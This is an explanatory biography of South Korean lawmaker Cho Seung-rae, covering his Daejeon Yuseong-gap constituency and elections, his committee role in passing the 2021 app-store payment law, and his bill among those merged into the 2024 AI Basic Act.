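# Cho Seung-rae: South Korean lawmaker for Daejeon Yuseong-gap

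## Education, early political work and election for Yuseong-gap

Cho Seung-rae (조승래) is a South Korean politician of the Democratic Party, which has governed since 2025, and a third-term member of the National Assembly for Yuseong-gap, a seat in the science city of Daejeon. He chairs the Assembly's finance committee. According to NewsTomato's *이형일 인사청문보고서 채택…이소영·홍지선은 '불발'* (2026), he chaired the meeting on 17 September 2026 at which the committee approved its report on Lee Hyoung-il, the nominee for finance minister and deputy prime minister for the economy. Earlier he was the party's secretary-general, who runs its organisation, finances and election operations, and before that its chief spokesperson. He also served as his party's secretary on the committee that handles science and telecoms bills. In December 2024 the Assembly merged his AI bill with 18 others into the AI Basic Act, South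 Korea's general AI law.

The Asia Business Daily's August 2025 notice, *Cho Seungrae Appointed as Secretary-General of the Democratic Party of Korea*, covers his career only from his Assembly committee work onward and omits his schooling and earlier jobs. In it, Jung Chung-rae, then the party's leader, called him a senior politician representing Chungcheong, the central region around Daejeon.

### How the Assembly works

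The Assembly has 300 members, who serve four-year terms. The Assembly Cho first joined sat from 30 May 2016 to 29 May 2020, according to 李's *韓国における第20代総選挙の分析*, a Japanese-language analysis of the 2016 election. Most members represent a single district, where the candidate with the most votes wins. The rest come from party lists, for which voters have cast a separate ballot since 2004. In 2016 the Democrats won 123 seats, 110 from districts and 13 from the list.

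Bills go first to standing committees, each with its own field, which also question the president's nominees for minister. The Assembly re-forms these committees halfway through each four-year term, and the parties bargain over who will chair which. In the most recent round, in June 2026, the Democrats were working to secure the finance, industry and national policy committees, which handle much of the legislation on growth and living costs, 송 (2026) reported in *경제·민생 입법 상임위 꾸리는 與... 정무위원장에 3선 유동수 하마평*. Yoo Dong-soo, a third-term member like Cho, was being talked about as the national policy chair.

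Each main party has a secretary (간사) on the committee, who negotiates the committee's agenda and bills for that party. English-language reports sometimes translate the title as "vice chair", which suggests a deputy to the chair and hides the partisan part of the job. At the September 2026 vote, for example, Bae Jun-young, the opposition People Power Party's secretary on the finance committee, said many concerns about the nominee remained unsettled. NewsTomato reported that his party went along with the report anyway because it did not want the government's top economic post to stay empty. Bae asked for supervision of the promises the nominee had made in return.

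### A second seat for Yuseong

Yuseong is a district of Daejeon known for its hot springs and for Daedeok Innopolis, a state-designated research and development zone where many government research institutes are based. It got its own National Assembly seat in 1996, and by 2016 it had two, Yuseong-gap and Yuseong-eul. "Gap" and "eul" are the usual Korean labels for the first and second seats in a divided district.

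The fullest account of the division is *제20대 총선을 통해 본 한국의 정책선거 현황분석*, a field study of the 2016 campaign by the public broadcaster KBS and the National Election Commission. Its Yuseong chapter is mainly about eul, the northern seat, which took in the neighbourhoods of Noeun 2, Noeun 3, Sinseong, Jeonmin, Gujeuk and Gwanpyeong. Jinjam, Oncheon 1, Oncheon 2 and Noeun 1 went to gap. The study doesn't mention Wonsinheung, which Yuseong District's *History* lists among the district's eleven administrative neighbourhoods. Since the study's list for eul looks complete, Wonsinheung must have gone to gap as well.

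It is less clear which side of the line the research institutions are on. The study places the Daedeok research complex in eul, along with the army, navy and air force colleges and four universities, including Chungnam National University and KAIST, the national science and technology university. The claim about the universities deserves some caution, because the study doesn't give a neighbourhood for any of the four campuses, and any campus in Oncheon 2 would be in gap by the study's own boundaries.

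According to the study, three neighbourhoods have many voters tied to the research complex, and one of them, Oncheon 2, is in Yuseong-gap. Earlier election results support this. In 2000 Lee Seong-woo, a researcher at one of the institutes, ran in the undivided district for the small Democratic Labor Party. In 2004 Lee Byeong-ryeong, an independent, made a similar appeal as the research complex's own candidate. The table compares their vote shares with those of Lee Sang-min, who won the district for the Democrats in 2012.

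| Neighbourhood | Seat from 2016 | Lee Seong-woo, 2000 | Lee Byeong-ryeong, 2004 | Lee Sang-min, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinjam | gap | 7% | 22% | 48% |
| Oncheon 1 | gap | 5% | 23% | 48% |
| Oncheon 2 | gap | 23% | 35% | 51% |
| Noeun 1 | gap | – | 28% | 53% |
| Noeun 2 | eul | – | – | 56% |
| Sinseong | eul | 27% | 36% | 52% |
| Jeonmin | eul | 23% | 32% | 56% |
| Gujeuk | eul | 19% | 34% | 55% |
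| Gwanpyeong | eul | – | – | 58% |

(A dash marks a neighbourhood with no separate figure for that year.)

In 2000, Oncheon 2 voted like Jeonmin, which the later boundary placed in the other constituency, and very differently from Oncheon 1, the adjacent entry in the table. Cho has therefore represented part of the research vote from the start, though the larger share lives in Yuseong-eul. He also inherited a fairly favourable constituency. The 2012 column shows that the Yuseong-gap neighbourhoods supported the Democrats slightly less than the Yuseong-eul ones, but still gave Lee Sang-min around half the vote in a three-way race.

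Before the 2016 campaign, KBS·중앙선거관리위원회 researchers interviewed four women from Noeun 2 and Sinseong, in the other Yuseong seat, eul. Three were married to institute scientists. The women thought of the research complex as a workplace and said living in a "science city" gave them no sense of community or other benefit. They also saw little point in a second Assembly member for Yuseong when they thought the existing members did their jobs so poorly. Four people are a very small sample, but Lee Seong-woo, who stood again in eul in 2016, also worried that relying too heavily on research workers, who were not a majority there, might provoke a backlash.

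### The elections of 2016 and 2020

Lee Sang-min, Yuseong's sitting member, had won the undivided district in 2004, 2008 and 2012. After the division he chose Yuseong-eul, which left Yuseong-gap without an incumbent. One of his aides told the researchers that Lee chose eul because he lived in Jeonmin, but would have been confident in either seat. Cho won Yuseong-gap for the Democrats on 13 April 2016.

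The election went well for new Democratic candidates, which few had expected. Forecasts favoured the ruling Saenuri Party, and members who had left the Democratic party shortly before the vote formed the core of a rival, the People's Party, which won 38 seats. 李 recounts that Saenuri lost its majority and its place as the largest party, and that turnout rose 3.8 points to 58.0%. The Democrats finished first by one seat, 123 to 122.

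In the seven elections from 1988 to 2012, the area that included Yuseong elected a member of the nationally largest party only once, in 2004. This was partly due to regional loyalty. Kim Jong-pil, a politician from nearby Buyeo, had built parties with a Chungcheong base, and their candidates won here in 1988 and 1996. Candidates' personal support also played a part. When the Democrats refused to nominate Lee Sang-min in 2008, he ran for the Liberty Forward Party, a Chungcheong-based conservative party, and still won. The party received 24.6% of the list vote in the eul neighbourhoods that year, but its share fell by half in 2012, after he had returned to the Democrats. The KBS·중앙선거관리위원회 study interprets this as a sign that the party's support there had depended on him, which seems right.

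Cho won Yuseong-gap in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and his party came first nationally each time. In *'Public Sentiment Barometer' Incheon and Chungcheong Also Show Overwhelming Victory*, Lim describes the Chungcheong region, which includes Daejeon, as a traditional gauge of the national mood. The Democrats won all seven Daejeon seats and 20 of the region's 28 in 2020, so it is difficult to separate any personal vote for Cho from the vote for his party.

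### The science pledges of March 2024

By the 2024 campaign, President Yoon Suk Yeol's government had cut the research and development budget, a grievance for the research institutes that mattered to the whole district. The Democrats made the cut their main theme in Yuseong. On 25 March, Cho and Hwang Jung-a, the party's candidate in Yuseong-eul, held a joint press conference at the foundation that promotes the research zone. Their statement accused Yoon of cutting Yuseong's "lifeblood" on his say-so, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jo Seung-rae and Hwang Jeong-ah "Leap to a Science Powerhouse"*.

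The two candidates' list began with a Daejeon Special Self-Governing City Act, which would give the city its own statute and a distinct status within local government. Sejong, the administrative city next door, is already a special self-governing city. The newspaper did not report which powers Daejeon would gain. The candidates also promised testbeds, or sites for trying out new technology, without specifying which technology, and they wanted to attract more science institutions and restore the research funding system.

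Other promises were more definite:

- a law reserving more than 5% of the national budget for research and development
- a new deputy prime minister for science and technology
- an aerospace research and development headquarters in Yuseong
- a block on moving the reactor design headquarters of Korea Electric Power's engineering company to Gimcheon, in North Gyeongsang Province
- a special act for "metropolitan economic zones", with one-stop support for start-ups

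Beyond science, the platform included support for a 4.5-day working week, state responsibility for childcare, and housing, job and savings help for young people. Cho called Yuseong "the center leading South Korea's science, technology, and future", and Hwang said a third-term member would have more influence.

Much of this had already come up in the 2016 race in Yuseong-eul, where the issues included the possible relocation of institutes to other regions and researchers' working conditions. Lee Sang-min wanted to bring back a government department dedicated to science policy, similar to the 2024 promise of a deputy prime minister. His Saenuri opponent, Kim Shin-ho, proposed an AI research institute. Detailed science policy has not always won votes in Yuseong, even among people who work in science. Lee Seong-woo, by then in the Justice Party, published a 129-page book of science pledges and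 launched it to a nearly empty press room when polls had him at around 6%.

Cho's 2024 promises also depended heavily on other people. A single member can introduce a bill for a special city act or a budget floor, but passing it takes a majority of the Assembly. Adding a deputy prime minister requires reorganising the government. The Democrats were then in opposition and were attacking the president's budget. The more local promises, on the aerospace and reactor design headquarters, depended on where other bodies chose to put their offices.

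### The 2024 result

Cho won his third term with 56.77% of the vote. Yoon So-sik of the People Power Party took 40.84%, and Wang Hyun-min of the small Reform New Party took 2.37%. The Democrats again won every seat in Daejeon. The vote shares in the table come from The Asia Business Daily's *People Power Party's Crushing Defeat*, and the margins are the differences between those shares.

| Seat | Democratic winner | Share | People Power Party candidate | Share | Margin (points) |
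|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuseong-eul | Hwang Jung-a | 59.26% | Lee Sang-min | 37.69% | 21.57 |
| Yuseong-gap | Cho Seung-rae | 56.77% | Yoon So-sik | 40.84% | 15.93 |
| Seo-gu-eul | Park Beom-gye | 54.58% | Yang Hong-gyu | 42.87% | 11.71 |
| Seo-gu-gap | Jang Jong-tae | 52.83% | Jo Su-yeon | 41.43% | 11.40 |
| Dong-gu | Jang Cheol-min | 53.28% | Yoon Chang-hyun | 45.06% | 8.22 |
| Daedeok-gu | Park Jeong-hyun | 50.92% | Park Kyung-ho | 43.05% | 7.87 |
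| Jung-gu | Park Yong-gap | 52.08% | Lee Eun-gwon | 47.91% | 4.17 |

The two Yuseong seats produced the widest margins in the city. The KBS·중앙선거관리위원회 study had noted eight years earlier that the western districts of Seo and Yuseong leaned further towards progressive candidates than the eastern ones, and the 2024 table shows the same divide, so roughly this result would be expected even without the research cuts. The cuts may have hurt the government in Yuseong and widened the gap, but these figures cannot show by how much.

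Lee Sang-min, whose choice of seat had left Yuseong-gap open for Cho in 2016, lost in Yuseong-eul in 2024. He had changed parties again, this time to the People Power Party, and was seeking a sixth term. His voters had followed him out of the Democratic camp in 2008, but too few did so in 2024. His defeat made Cho the longer-serving of Yuseong's two members.

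## Work on the Assembly's science and ICT committee

In his second term, from May 2020 to May 2024, Cho was the Democrats' party secretary on the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee. This job also appears as "spokesperson", "whip" or "floor leader" in English versions of Korean articles.

| When | Cho's post |
|---|---|
| By September 2020, until at least November 2021 | Party secretary for the Democrats, then the ruling party |
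| July 2021 | Chair of the agenda coordination committee on the app-store payment bill |
| End of May 2022 | Committee member |
| Probably from mid-2022 | Party secretary for the Democrats, by then in opposition, with Jung Chung-rae as chair |

On the last row, The Asia Business Daily noted in 2025 that Jung and Cho had worked together as chair and secretary in the 21st Assembly, but gave no dates. Lee Won-wook, another Democrat, was chair in June 2021, so Jung most likely took over after the mid-term reshuffle of committees in 2022. The newspaper's notice lists no committee for Cho's first or third term, so it is not evidence that he served on this one continuously.

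His part in the app-store payment law is the best example of how he worked as secretary. Koreans often call the law the "Google Gapjil Prevention Act". *Gapjil* means bullying by the more powerful side in a relationship.

### Google's billing plan and seven rival bills

When someone buys an episode of an online comic or a music subscription inside an app, the app store can collect the money through its own billing system and keep a commission of up to 30%. Until 2020 Google required only games to use its system. It then announced that all apps selling digital content would have to use it, starting in January 2021 for new apps and October 2021 for existing ones.

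Joselgina, in *With the 30% App Toll Imminent*, calculated the effect on music creators. A service that gives creators 70% of its revenue pays them 70 won on a 100-won sale. If Google takes 30 won first, they get 70% of the remaining 70 won, or 49 won. Korean developers surveyed by the science ministry expected to pay Google an extra 88.5 billion to 156.8 billion won a year, according to KED Global's *S.Korea curbs in-app payment plans by Google, Apple* (2021). Google maintained that the change would affect only about 100 apps in Korea.

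Park Sung-joong, the secretary for the main opposition party, soon to be renamed the People Power Party, filed a bill in response on 11 August 2020, as Jo reported in *Assemblyman Park Sung-joong Proposes Bill to Ban 30% Increase in Google App Fees*. Cho announced his own on 8 September. Both bills would have stopped dominant app stores from forcing a payment method on developers.

Cho's bill would also have banned unjustified delays or deletions in app reviews and the obstruction of developers who wanted to register with a rival store, according to Jo's *Rep. Jo Seung-rae Leads Bill to Prevent App Market Abuse*. It would have required store operators to protect users over payments and refunds, and allowed the Korea Communications Commission, then the telecoms and broadcasting regulator, to inspect operators, demand documents and order changes. The additional bans were a response to complaints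 that the global stores had pressed Korean game companies into exclusive releases and removed a Korean comics app, Lezhin Comics, over adult content.

According to Bu's *In-App Payment Mandate Ban Is Essential*, seven such bills were pending by March 2021: three from Democrats, three from the People Power Party and one from an independent, Yang Jeong-suk. The law that eventually passed was a committee alternative, a single text the committee wrote to replace several bills. Some later reports call Cho its main proposer, which gives him a bit too much credit for the idea. He contributed more by getting it through the committee.

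### Deadlock in the committee

At first the two parties cooperated. In October 2020 the party secretaries and committee staff were merging Park's and Cho's bills with one by the Democrat Hong Jeong-min, and Park said the framework was settled. Within a month Park was warning against hasty legislation. Cho asked whether Park had filed his own bill without thinking it through, and told him to withdraw it.

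Joselgina reported suspicions that lobbying had changed the opposition's mind. The US Embassy and Kim & Chang, the law firm representing Google, had both approached committee members, and the talks reportedly included warnings that the bill might breach the Korea–US free trade agreement. The claim that lobbying caused the reversal is not established, since it rests mostly on unnamed officials and industry figures, several of them on the Democratic side.

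A public hearing on 9 November 2020 did little to help. The committee heard from two game-industry witnesses, a lawyer and a professor, but from none of the internet companies and start-ups that the new policy would hurt most. Lee Byung-tae, a KAIST professor whom the People Power Party had recommended, accused the Assembly of siding with certain large corporations. Cho replied that the opposite argument amounted to protecting Google.

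The bill subcommittee agreed in February 2021 to ban forced in-app payment, but the Democrats complained that its People Power Party chair refused to advance the agreed clauses first. When Google offered lower fees in March, the Democrats welcomed the cut but kept pressing for the law because developers would still be tied to the same billing system.

Cho also looked for allies abroad. On 8 June he and Lee Won-wook hosted an online conference with Regina Cobb, an Arizona legislator whose similar bill had passed her state's House but failed in its Senate. In *Korea-US Congress, "Must Establish Law to Ban Google's Forced In-App Payment"*, Koo quoted Cho as saying that Google's policy would hurt consumers as well as small and medium-sized developers.

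Committee business then stalled because the People Power Party wanted the committee to request a state audit of TBS, a Seoul broadcaster the party accused of bias, and the Democrats refused. On 16 June, 314 bills were waiting and the committee had dealt with only 69, Cha reported in *Branded as the 'Perennial Last Place'*. A member of Park's staff denied that his party was boycotting the committee and said it had offered to accept the June schedule if the committee would at least put the audit request on its agenda.

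Cho responded on 21 June by submitting a request under the National Assembly Act to convene the subcommittee that Park chaired, and seven of its eleven members backed it. He accused Park of cancelling an agreed schedule and argued that complaints about unfair broadcasts should go to the broadcasting regulator.

The same standoff held up the Data Basic Act, a framework law for the data industry. Cha reported in *Orbiting Science Committee* that Cho said the country needed a legal foundation for a data economy. Cho argued that only the lack of meetings was delaying the act, since the opposition had filed two bills of its own and the parties had settled the issues. The science ministry had also listed the act among its urgent bills. It became law later in 2021.

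### How the bill got out of committee

On 24 June 2021 Lee Won-wook sent the payment bill to an agenda coordination committee, a small panel that reviews a disputed bill before the full committee votes. Kang reports in *Google Abuse Prevention Act Referred to Agenda Coordination Committee* that the panel had three Democrats, two People Power Party members and one independent, and needed a two-thirds vote to approve a bill. The independent, Yang, had filed one of the seven bills herself. With her vote the Democrats had the four they needed, so the opposition could not block them.

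Cho chaired this panel, which had been expected to decide at its second meeting, on 15 July. The opposition members did not attend that meeting. The panel instead took more time to consider the ministries' views, and Cho called on the absent members to return for a third meeting on 20 July. Koo reported in *Google Gapjil Prevention Act Will Definitely Be Passed on the 20th* that Cho answered the demand for more deliberation by listing what had already taken place: three rounds of subcommittee review, a public hearing and two panel sessions with industry groups and ministries.

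He had a good point about the time spent. But the panel could approve the bill without any opposition votes, and a Democratic official had said in June that it would pass even if the talks produced no agreement. The opposition could take part during the extra five days, but it had little chance of changing the outcome.

The full committee passed the bill on 20 July while the People Power Party stayed away. The party's members objected that the Democrats had rushed the amended text without assessing its side effects, according to KED Global's *S.Korea closer to banning Google's in-app billing system* (2021). They had earlier raised concerns about overlapping regulation and friction with the United States. Google had put off full adoption of its plan until March 2022 and halved its commission for comics, music and e-book apps to 15%. The commission on games stayed at 30%, and Korean game companies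 had paid Google about 765.5 billion won in commissions in 2020.

### The judiciary committee and the final vote

Bills from other committees go through the Legislation and Judiciary Committee before the whole Assembly votes. The committee passed this bill on 25 August after the People Power Party's members walked out over how the acting chair, Park Ju-min, was running the meeting.

The committee also deleted two clauses, as Koo reported in *'Google Gapjil Prevention Act' Passed by the Legislative Judiciary Committee*. The first, a measure Cho had proposed in September 2020, would have stopped app stores from pressuring developers to stay off rival stores. The second concerned discriminatory conditions. The Fair Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, and the Korea Communications Commission had been disputing who should police such conduct, and the Democrats gave way to the Fair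 Trade Commission to save time. The bill kept its bans on forced payment, unjustified review delays and unjustified deletions.

On 31 August, after months of boycotts and walkouts, the Assembly passed the law by 180 votes to none, with 188 members present. The Democrats had 171 seats, so at least nine votes came from outside the party. This fits an opposition official's statement to Kang in June that the official's party knew forced payment harmed Korean companies but could not accept rushed legislation.

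### The companies' objections

Google argued that lawmakers had paid too little attention to users. It said refunds, fraud and unauthorised charges would be harder to handle if each developer built its own payment system. Apple made a similar case, and warned that the bill would "undermine their privacy protection", according to DW's *S. Korea clamps down on Big Tech payment systems* (2021). Both companies defended their commissions as standard for the industry and fair payment for a safe, global marketplace.

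Supporters mostly answered with arguments about market power. Cho said the Assembly had a duty to protect developers and consumers from "the tyranny of big tech companies". On trade, the committee's Democrats had help from the Coalition for App Fairness, a group set up by Epic Games, Spotify and Match Group to oppose the stores' practices. Kim reported in *US App Fairness Coalition Supports 'Google Gapjil Prevention Act'* that the coalition's representative met them on 3 August and predicted that the dispute would not damage free trade between the two countries. The coalition's members stood to gain from the law, which weakens its reassurance. The law partly answered the refund objection by requiring stores to set out payment and refund terms in their user agreements.

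The legal scholar Yunsieg Kim argued in *Does the Anti-Google Law Actually Help Google and Hurt Startups?* that the right to switch payment systems could be worthless to the small developers who most need it. Many customers like entering their card details once and using them in every app. A popular app can survive losing the people who won't bother with a second payment system, but a small one may not. Kim also expected Google and Apple to drop their voluntary fee cuts once the law passed.

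The second prediction looks weak, since Google's fees still started at 15% in August 2026. The first is harder to judge because Google and Apple charged so much on outside payments that developers had little reason to switch.

### From the 2021 audit to the 2026 fines

The law came into force on 14 September 2021. On 5 October, during the Assembly's annual audit of the Korea Communications Commission, Cho complained that neither store showed any sign of responding to it. Developers had told him that official guidance was inadequate. He asked the regulator to inform them of their new rights and to consult the industry, including start-ups, on the enforcement decree, which sets out the detailed rules under the law. The commission's chair, Han Sang-hyuk, replied that it was asking Google and Apple whether they were willing to comply and would discuss countermeasures, according to Cha's *KCC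 Needs to Prepare Follow-up Measures for Google Fair Trade Act* (2021).

In November, Google proposed to allow other payment systems inside apps and charge a commission four percentage points lower on purchases made through them. Cho called it a trick that left developers choosing between commissions of 30% and 26%. He was right about the economics, because a developer that switched also had to pay its own payment company, whose fees could easily cancel out the saving. He gave Google some credit for making a proposal, which Apple had not yet done.

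In February 2022 the regulator approved the decree, which counted indirect restrictions on other payment methods as forced payment. Google still blocked updates from April to apps that linked to outside payment pages, and it planned to remove those apps from 1 June. The video services Wavve and TVING raised the price of passes bought through Google's store by 15%, and the Naver and Kakao comics services raised theirs by 20%.

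On 31 May, Cho called the policy a "direct challenge to domestic legal order", as Cha reported in *Google's Push for In-App Payments*. He criticised the regulator for talking only about investigating afterwards, blamed large Korean law firms for helping Google get around the law, and promised further legislation if necessary. In June, he held a policy forum on how the law was working.

The regulator opened its investigation that August and notified the companies in October 2023 of fines of up to 68 billion won. The case then stalled for three years. 서 (2026), in *637억원 과징금보다 무거운 3년의 공백*, blamed the political fight over the commission. Two of its chairs resigned under threat of impeachment, in December 2023 and July 2024, and the Assembly suspended a third by impeaching her three days after she took office. A successor body, the Korea Media and Communications Commission, replaced the regulator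 in October 2025 but had no quorum until April 2026. Impeachment requires a majority of the Assembly's members, which only Cho's party, the Democrats, could supply, so the party shares responsibility for the delay in enforcing a law it had hurried to pass, whatever the merits of the impeachments.

The new commission finally fined Google 42.9 billion won and Apple 20.81 billion won on 28 October 2026. Nam described this as the first enforcement of the 2021 provisions in *Korea fines Google, Apple combined $47.6 mil. over in-app payment practices* (2026). The commission found that the 26% fee and other conditions had in effect forced developers to use the stores' billing, much as Cho had argued five years earlier. According to The Investor, investigators had also counted more than 10,000 app reviews that exceeded Google's stated period and 1,658 that took Apple more than 48 hours.

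Another finding was that from 2015 to January 2023, Apple calculated its commission on prices that included value-added tax for Korean developers but excluded it for foreign developers. The difference was an estimated 149.6 billion won, about seven times Apple's fine. Google's fine equals roughly ten days of its store's commissions in Korea in 2020, which were estimated at 1.5 trillion won for the year.

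The law keeps the fines low, with a ceiling of 1% to 2% of related Korean sales, compared with 10% of worldwide sales in the European Union (안 and 정, 2026, *구글·애플 '인앱결제 강제' 과징금 637억⋯3년 만에 결론*). The accompanying orders may matter more to developers. Google and Apple must allow links to outside payment pages and revise their fees within three months of receiving the orders.

Google had already announced in March 2026 that it would allow outside payments and lower its fees, and it plans to make the changes in Korea from the end of December. Apple disputes the penalty but must submit a compliance plan this month, according to Newsway's *거세지는 앱마켓 압박에···구글 '백기', 애플은?* (2026).

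## His AI bill and the AI Basic Act

In February 2023 a subcommittee of the science and ICT committee approved a general AI law that combined seven bills. The science ministry backed the text, but it then stalled, according to Legal 500, a guide to law firms. Legal 500's *South Korea* records that nine AI bills lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Cho was probably the Democrats' party secretary on the committee in early 2023, so he would normally have handled the AI text, though he did not necessarily help draft it.

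A December 2022 bill would have let companies launch AI services freely, with the state stepping in only after something went wrong. Only operators in high-risk areas would have had to notify users in advance and take steps to make their systems trustworthy. Shin & Kim (2023), in *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향*, listed the bill alongside several narrower proposals, including one to label AI-made content. The Assembly dropped the "permit first, regulate later" rule after civil society groups objected, but two members put it back into their own bills in 2024.

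### One of nineteen bills

Members of the new Assembly, which opened on 30 May 2024, had to start again and filed 19 AI bills. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) sorts them by party. Five came from the People Power Party, then in government, and 12 from the opposition. The law firm lists the other two, under the names of Cho and the People Power Party's Lee In-seon, as joint bills of the ruling and opposition parties. Every other bill on the list has one name, so Cho and Lee probably led one each, with support from both sides.

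The firm's list doesn't give the title, number or date of Cho's bill, or describe its clauses. His bill was not among the 11 AI bills pending on 31 October 2024, when the lawyers' group Minbyun and three other civil society organisations (2024) reviewed them in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*. The committee merged all 19 bills on 26 November, so his was apparently one of eight that arrived in the four weeks between. Three of the others came in a single week in mid-November, from Lee Hae-min, Chung Dong-young and Choi Min-hee, according to Shin & Kim's (2024) weekly bulletin on new legislation.

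Hwang Jung-a, the member for Yuseong-eul, also filed one of the late bills, so both of Yuseong's lawmakers sponsored bills among the 19. Bae Jun-young, later the People Power Party's secretary on Cho's finance committee, filed one of the earlier ones.

Jo In-cheol, a Democrat from Gwangju, is easy to mistake for Cho because English-language reports often spell both surnames "Jo". He introduced his bill, the Act on Fostering the Artificial Intelligence Industry and Securing Trust (number 2200673), in June 2024, months before Cho's. It offered support for AI businesses, research, trial projects and clusters of AI companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Laying the Foundation for the Advancement of South Korea's AI Industry*. It also called for an emergency stop function in AI products, which the civil society groups liked, though they wanted it only for high-risk systems. Ahn Cheol-soo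 and Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party used nearly the same title for their bills, so the title doesn't help readers tell Jo and Cho apart.

### From the hearing to the final vote

The committee held its first public hearing on the new bills in September 2024. Experts debated whether the law should put promotion or regulation first, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024). Bae Kyung-hoon, director of LG's AI research institute, suggested a minimal set of standards.

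Before the act passed, the government launched a National AI Committee on 26 September and planned to open an AI safety institute in November. The act later gave both bodies a legal basis.

The bills went through subcommittee in November. By the 22nd, the two parties were close enough that Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* called passage that year increasingly likely. The same cross-party agreement covered repealing a ten-year-old law that critics blamed for shrinking mobile phone discounts.

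On 26 November the full committee decided not to send the 19 bills to the plenary, according to DataGuidance's *South Korea*. This is the usual step when a committee alternative goes forward in their place, so Cho's bill never came to a final vote under his own name.

The Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the alternative on 17 December. Members disagreed about the scope of the law and about copyright in the data used to train AI. There were also objections to a new clause that let the science ministry investigate companies. The committee passed the bill after the ministry said further legislation could follow, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*.

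The Assembly passed the act in a plenary vote on 26 December 2024. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* describes "overwhelming bipartisan support" despite the turmoil over President Yoon's declaration of martial law and his impeachment. Cho was then the Democrats' chief spokesperson. The government promulgated the act on 21 January 2025 as Law No. 20676, and it came into force on 22 January 2026.

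The Assembly had already amended the AI Basic Act by then. The amendment, promulgated on 20 January 2026, turned the National AI Committee into the National AI Strategy Committee and gave it more members and a wider mandate. It also defined "training data" and created a legal basis for AI research institutes, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

### What the act requires

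The first half of the act is mostly about promoting AI. The science minister must draw up a national AI plan every three years with the other ministries concerned. The president chairs the national committee, and most of its members must come from outside government. The state can support research, technical standards, training data, data centres, start-ups, specialist training and expansion abroad.

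The duties on companies fall mainly on two kinds of AI. Generative AI produces text, sound, images or video. High-impact AI can seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights, and is used in an area listed in the act, such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring or loan decisions. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, also lists public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for a service and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add more areas by decree.

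A company must first check whether its system counts as high-impact, and can ask the ministry to decide. If it does, the company must:

- run a risk management plan
- be able to explain the system's results and give an outline of its training data
- protect users and keep a person in charge of oversight
- document what it has done

Companies must also tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, label generated output, and mark deepfakes clearly. Developers of systems trained with more than a set amount of computation must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report the results to the minister. Larger foreign companies without an office in Korea must appoint a representative there.

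Summaries of the act by DataGuidance and the law firm Shin & Kim differ on whether high-impact AI must be assessed for its effect on basic rights. DataGuidance says the assessment is compulsory. Shin & Kim says companies need only make an effort to obtain one, but public bodies must give preference to products that have been assessed. Shin & Kim's summary is safer to rely on because it cites the relevant article and follows its wording more closely.

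If the ministry suspects that a company has neglected its risk management or failed to label generated content, it can investigate and order the company to stop or correct the problem. The company faces a fine only if it disobeys. A company can be fined without such an order if it doesn't tell users in advance that a product uses AI or doesn't appoint a Korean representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000 at the time), compared with a fine roughly 1,400 times as large for Google under the app-store law.

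### How much came from Cho's bill

Most of these provisions were already circulating before Cho filed his bill. The table compares the 11 bills that the civil society groups reviewed at the end of October with the act that passed eight weeks later.

| Provision | The 11 earlier bills | The act |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | In most, human intellectual abilities reproduced electronically | Essentially the same |
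| Term for risky systems | "High-risk-area AI" in nine, "high-risk AI" in two | "High-impact AI" |
| Outright bans | One bill, which left the list to a decree | None |
| National AI committee | Ten bills, five placing it under the president and five under the prime minister | Chaired by the president |
| AI safety institute | Two bills | Yes |
| Labels for generative AI | Six bills | Yes |
| School pupils' assessment as a risky area | Not named in any | Yes |
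| Impact assessment | One bill, as a duty to make an effort | A duty to make an effort |
| Right to an explanation and to object | One bill | A general principle that people should receive an explanation |
| Penalties for neglecting high-risk duties | None | A fine for disobeying an order |

The act's main additions were therefore the term "high-impact", the entry on schools and a working system of penalties. Cho's bill could have contributed to any of them, but so could the other seven late bills or the committee's own drafting. Most of the penalties depend on the ministry's power to investigate, which first appeared in the committee's alternative. Cho can't be credited with any particular clause just because his name is on one of the 19 bills.

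The joint sponsorship is more distinctive. Nearly all the other bills came from one side or the other, and the law needed both sides to pass as smoothly as it did. Cho and Lee In-seon's two bills arrived just before the parties settled. They may have laid the groundwork for the compromise, but the timing fits equally well if the parties had already agreed and the bills reflected that agreement.

It is also hard to tell from his sponsorship how strictly he wanted to regulate AI. He had earlier backed the Data Basic Act to promote one industry and the app-store law to restrain another. Neither law was about AI, so they are weak evidence of his views on AI risk.

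### Too much promotion or too much paperwork

The civil society groups thought most of the bills favoured industry. They argued that Korea already had a law for promoting new technology and that the government had set aside 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025. To show that AI was already affecting people's lives, they cited KB Kookmin Bank, which dismissed 240 call-centre workers in December 2023 after introducing an AI service, and an industrial robot that crushed a worker to death after mistaking him for a box. They wanted bans on the most dangerous uses, an independent regulator, and rights for anyone affected by an AI decision, including people who never use the system.

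The last demand addresses a gap. If an AI system rejects someone's benefit claim, the system's "user" may be the agency that bought it rather than the person who made the claim. The groups complained that most of the bills left this unclear.

The science ministry answered that AI adoption was at an early stage, that regulation should stay minimal, and that penalties would need social consensus. The groups asked why only the penalties needed consensus. But the text that passed in December included fines. It did not include the bans or the independent regulator the groups wanted, and the ministry both promotes and regulates the industry.

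양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, made a similar criticism after the act had passed. The article places the Korean law between a European model based on basic rights and an American one based on industry, but closer to the American. It finds nothing in the act about social security and recommends filling the gap by decree, with seats for welfare groups on the national committee. This slightly overstates the gap, because the act's high-impact list covers public bodies' decisions on eligibility for services, which should include many welfare decisions.

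Companies, by contrast, feared that the vague term "high-impact" could cover far too much, although they welcomed the end of legal uncertainty and the promise of support, according to 전 (2025) in *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*. ITIF (2025), an American technology policy think tank, argued that the duties would produce more paperwork than accountability.

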